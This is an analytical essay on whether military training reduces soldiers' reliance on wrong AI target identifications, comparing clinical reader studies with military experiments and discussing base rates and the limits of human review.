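A dermatologist checking a network's diagnosis and a soldier checking a machine's target identification both classify an image, see the machine's answer and then decide. This suggests that training should affect their reliance on the machine in similar ways.

The formula for net gain isn't specific to medicine, but it isn't evidence that training changes soldiers' reliance on a machine in the same way as doctors' reliance. Michael Hay, the Army psychologist, warns in his Modern War Institute article that the Army cannot assume lessons from civilian studies will hold on the battlefield.

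If the clinical findings carry over to soldiers, the least trained soldiers would benefit most from correct machine identifications and would also follow wrong ones most often. Highly trained soldiers would follow wrong identifications less often, but would still follow some.

### Which predictions have military support

The prediction that less-trained soldiers gain more from good advice has only clinical support, from reader studies such as the one in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*. The military experiments did not compare these gains across soldiers with different training. This is still the safest prediction to apply to soldiers, because it depends mostly on less accurate people having more mistakes to correct. The prediction would fail if soldiers ignored the machine or were already as accurate as it is.

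The clinical gains are smaller than one recent summary suggests. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, reports that AI assistance raised generalists' sensitivity by 27.9 points, from 64.6% to 92.5%. But those two percentages match the figures that Salinas and colleagues gave for generalists alone and AI alone. The 27.9 points therefore seem to be the gap between generalists and the software, which is much larger than the improvement generalists get from using it.

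The prediction that less trained people follow wrong AI advice more often has some military support. The West Point cadets followed such advice about half as often as young civilians. However, this is only indirect evidence about differences between more and less trained soldiers.

There is direct evidence that trained people still follow wrong identifications. Some of the cadets did, and so did the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. But neither case shows whether more training would have helped.

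A 2024 Australian experiment contradicts the assumption behind all these predictions, that the machine's answer affects the decision. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets act as a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. The cadets each watched 12 short clips in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided each time whether to fire. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed how often the cadets chose correctly.

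The cadets made enough mistakes that help could have improved their choices. In the clearer footage of one set of clips, the team's statistical model implies that they chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera, which means they usually fired at the person with the camera. The published results don't show whether correct labels helped in those clips.

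Dobos and colleagues warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which probably encouraged them to trust their own eyes. The estimates are also imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points between right and wrong labels. The experiment is good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to a machine, but it doesn't show that they rarely defer.

### Three meanings of experience

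In the skin studies, experience mostly means skill at the task. Horowitz and Kahn studied knowledge of AI. The West Point cadets differed from the public in general military training, as well as in skill at the task and knowledge of AI.

The evidence is strongest for skill at the task. Skilled people can check the machine's advice against their own judgment, which is probably why very experienced radiologists and nurses with wound-care training did better when the advice was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among pathology experts, using a score that runs from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its answer completely. Experts with over fifteen years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. The score combines responses to right and wrong advice, so the more experienced group may simply have been less willing to change their answers, even when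 the AI was right.

Knowledge of AI could help a soldier recognise when a system is working outside the conditions it was built for. But there is little evidence that it stops people from deferring to wrong advice, and it made no significant difference in the West Point regression. A political declaration on military AI, quoted by Kahn and colleagues and endorsed by nearly 60 countries, nonetheless asks states to train personnel to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of these systems in order to reduce automation bias. The clinical evidence suggests that training personnel to recognise targets themselves would reduce it more.

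General military training covers discipline, procedure and decisions under pressure, and it seems to change how people see a situation. In *Leading the Convoy*, a simulation study, military and civilian participants perceived the same events differently and made different decisions. Military training also varies in length and type. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) examined these separately, comparing junior cadets with senior ones and cadets with privates.

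An infantry sergeant who starts operating sonar after twenty years' service is a beginner at that task. If the clinical findings carry over, the sergeant will probably rely on the machine much as other novices do.

### How a soldier's situation differs from a clinician's

Dermatologists can always look at the lesion, but the evidence available to soldiers varies more. The Australian cadets could see what the stranger was holding, and the labels barely affected them. Participants in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues could no longer see the picture, and they often deferred to the machine. Soldiers who see only the machine's conclusion should therefore be much easier to mislead than clinicians. According to the NZ Herald, the Israeli system Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. A reviewer can't check that score without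 going back to the intelligence behind it.

Soldiers face deliberate deception, which clinicians do not, and this should make them easier to mislead. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) cites open-source reports of Chinese army exercises in which one side aimed its strikes at decoys and lost about half its forces. A human reviewer can catch the error when a pattern confuses only the software, but a convincing dummy tank may fool both.

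Talbert also describes a training exercise in which someone avoided an AI surveillance system by lowering their head and wearing a simple disguise. An analyst later recognised the person's uneven walk in the footage, but had rewound it only after another sensor suggested that the person had left the building.

Soldiers often have less time than clinicians, which probably makes them somewhat easier to mislead. Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving their pathology experts a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The experts gave way to misleading advice in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, however, their final estimates missed the true share of tumour cells by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. These averages are rough because they come from only 38 cases, and the earlier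 studies that the team cites have conflicting results on whether time pressure increases reliance on AI.

Fatigue could make soldiers more or less likely to follow misleading advice. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 active-duty personnel, all trained for the job, search sonar images of the sea floor while staying awake for more than 24 hours. Software marked likely threats, but it missed some and flagged some harmless objects. As the participants tired, their accuracy with the software held steady, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less.

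Lower trust should make tired soldiers less likely to follow wrong advice, but poorer judgment of their own answers should make them worse at choosing which advice to reject. The participants never searched without the software while tired, so the experiment can't show whether the software prevented a decline. They may also have lost trust because they had seen more of its mistakes.

Soldiers probably get less feedback than clinicians, which should make them easier to mislead. A dermatologist who removes a lesion can read the pathologist's report, while a soldier who approves a strike may never learn who or what it hit. Neither the West Point nor the drone experiment varied feedback, so its effect on soldiers is unknown. Smith and colleagues cite research by Madhavan and colleagues in which people trusted an automated aid less after it made errors on easy targets, even when it was perfect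 on hard ones. Without feedback, soldiers will notice mainly these obvious errors. They could distrust a machine for mistakes they would have caught anyway, while never learning about the plausible mistakes they accepted.

Rank and orders may also make soldiers more deferential. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets felt less responsible for their actions than civilians did when they disobeyed orders, even when they disobeyed for someone else's benefit. If commanders have told a crew to trust a machine, rejecting its identification may feel like disobedience, even though it isn't.

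A military hierarchy can also add checks. The NZ Herald reports that in the Israeli process, an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the list of targets. This second check helps much less if the officer doesn't examine the evidence because they assume the analyst already has.

Because nobody can undo a strike, soldiers should be harder to mislead into firing. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found that Israeli personnel were especially wary of AI recommendations when many civilians might die. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. But the same caution could lead a soldier to accept a wrong "harmless" label too readily. It also offers less protection against firing by mistake when holding fire could be fatal too, as the Patriot crew believed.

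Real targets can be much rarer than cancers are among suspicious lesions. Smith and colleagues say that undersea operators may search entire sets of sonar data without finding a threat. People tend to stop searching too early when targets are rare, so soldiers should be more likely than clinicians to miss something the machine has not flagged. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore the objects it does flag.

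### Why rare targets make review harder

Suppose a machine examines 1,000 objects, of which 40 are hostile. It flags 36 of these and 48 harmless ones. The machine has classified almost 95% of the objects correctly, but more than half of its flags are wrong. A person then reviews the 84 flagged objects.

| What the reviewer does | Hostile objects approved | Harmless objects approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
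|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 36 | 48 | 57% |
| Overturns half of the false flags | 36 | 24 | 40% |
| Overturns three quarters of the false flags | 36 | 12 | 25% |
| Rejects half of all flags, right or wrong | 18 | 24 | 57% |

If better training raises the share of false flags that a reviewer overturns from half to three quarters, the reviewer approves half as many harmless objects, but a quarter of the approved targets are still wrong.

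The reviewer in the last row shows why reluctance to follow a machine is a poor measure of safety. This reviewer approves only half of the machine's recommendations, which spares 24 harmless objects but also lets 18 hostile ones go. An approved target is just as likely to be wrong as if nobody had reviewed it.

As with the Patriots in Iraq, most of the difficulty comes from how rare the targets are. If 400 of the 1,000 objects were hostile and the machine made errors at the same rates, it would flag 360 hostile objects and 30 harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags would be wrong before any review. A system that performs well in a test with many targets can therefore be wrong in most of its flags in the field, where they are rare.

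### The dispute over human review

In the dispute over autonomous weapons, some people consider trained reviewers a worthwhile safeguard, while others argue that reviewers who defer to the machine offer little protection. Both sides could use the example above, since the better reviewer spares 36 of the 48 harmless objects and approves the other 12.

The case for review rests partly on militaries' control over the people who use their systems. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that militaries can train and test users and set rules for them, and may be able to manage the risks better than companies can. The West Point results fit this view if training explains them.

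Kahn writes that having a "human-in-the-loop" creates a false sense of security, and that human control can make things worse. US Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. Her argument therefore supports a human reviewer only where that person can catch the machine's errors.

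ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, argues that automation bias, short decision times and the speed of machines systematically turn human supervision into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. The experimental evidence does not support so strong a claim. The West Point cadets rejected most wrong advice, the Australian cadets largely ignored the labels, and the Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes recommended by AI.

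But nobody in those experiments had to review hundreds of targets in a day, with commanders waiting and their own unit in danger. ARI may be right about such conditions, though for now its claim is a plausible prediction, and so is the hope that training would still work under them.

Review can also encourage commanders to accept a less accurate machine. In the example, suppose they lower the system's threshold because they trust their well-trained reviewer, and it now flags 38 hostile objects and 144 harmless ones. The reviewer still overturns three quarters of the false flags but approves the other 36, more than the weaker reviewer approved under the original setting. Whether training protects anyone therefore depends on how commanders respond to it.

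Machine target identification could lead to more attacks even if reviewers caught every error. Shereshevsky points out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and that armed forces have often held back partly because they could find and strike only so many. A machine that finds far more lawful targets weakens that limit. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest stricter rules on civilian harm for strikes that rely on these systems, which would address this risk.

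### The triage trap

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that a reviewer may never see the alternatives needed to reject a wrong target. In what he calls the triage trap, the system has already filtered out the other plausible targets, and the commander can only approve or reject what is left. This differs from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends.

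In the 1,000-object example, the reviewer never sees the four hostile objects the machine failed to flag. Missing them would be an ordinary omission error. Talbert goes further and argues that the system might also leave out evidence that a flagged object is harmless. Even a reviewer who is good at recognising vehicles would have little reason to object if shown a vehicle beside a weapons store, but not the earlier footage of it delivering food.

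The clinical experiments can't show how serious this problem is. *Man, Machine, or Both?* notes that reader studies use lesions that someone has already selected, cropped and confirmed. In the studies of misleading advice, the readers were also shown the same image that the software analyzed, so the software could not leave out anything they needed to see.

Talbert supports his argument mainly with examples, and one of them, the Patriot shootdowns, may fit it better than he realises. In his account, the crews could see the alternatives but gave them too little weight. But the British inquiry found that the crew that fired on the Tornado could not see the wider air picture, which is much closer to the trap he describes.

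Talbert proposes that military doctrine should require systems to show competing explanations, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty. He also suggests that one person should find a target and another authorise the strike, giving a one-sentence reason. Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. These measures would take time and staff, and he accepts that some would be impractical in missile defence, where crews have only seconds.

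He also proposes showing the machine's recommendation first and its confidence score only after the analyst has recorded a judgment. This might stop a high score from swaying the analyst, but the recommendation still could. Most of the clinical experiments went further by having readers answer before they saw any advice, and many readers still gave up correct answers after seeing it.
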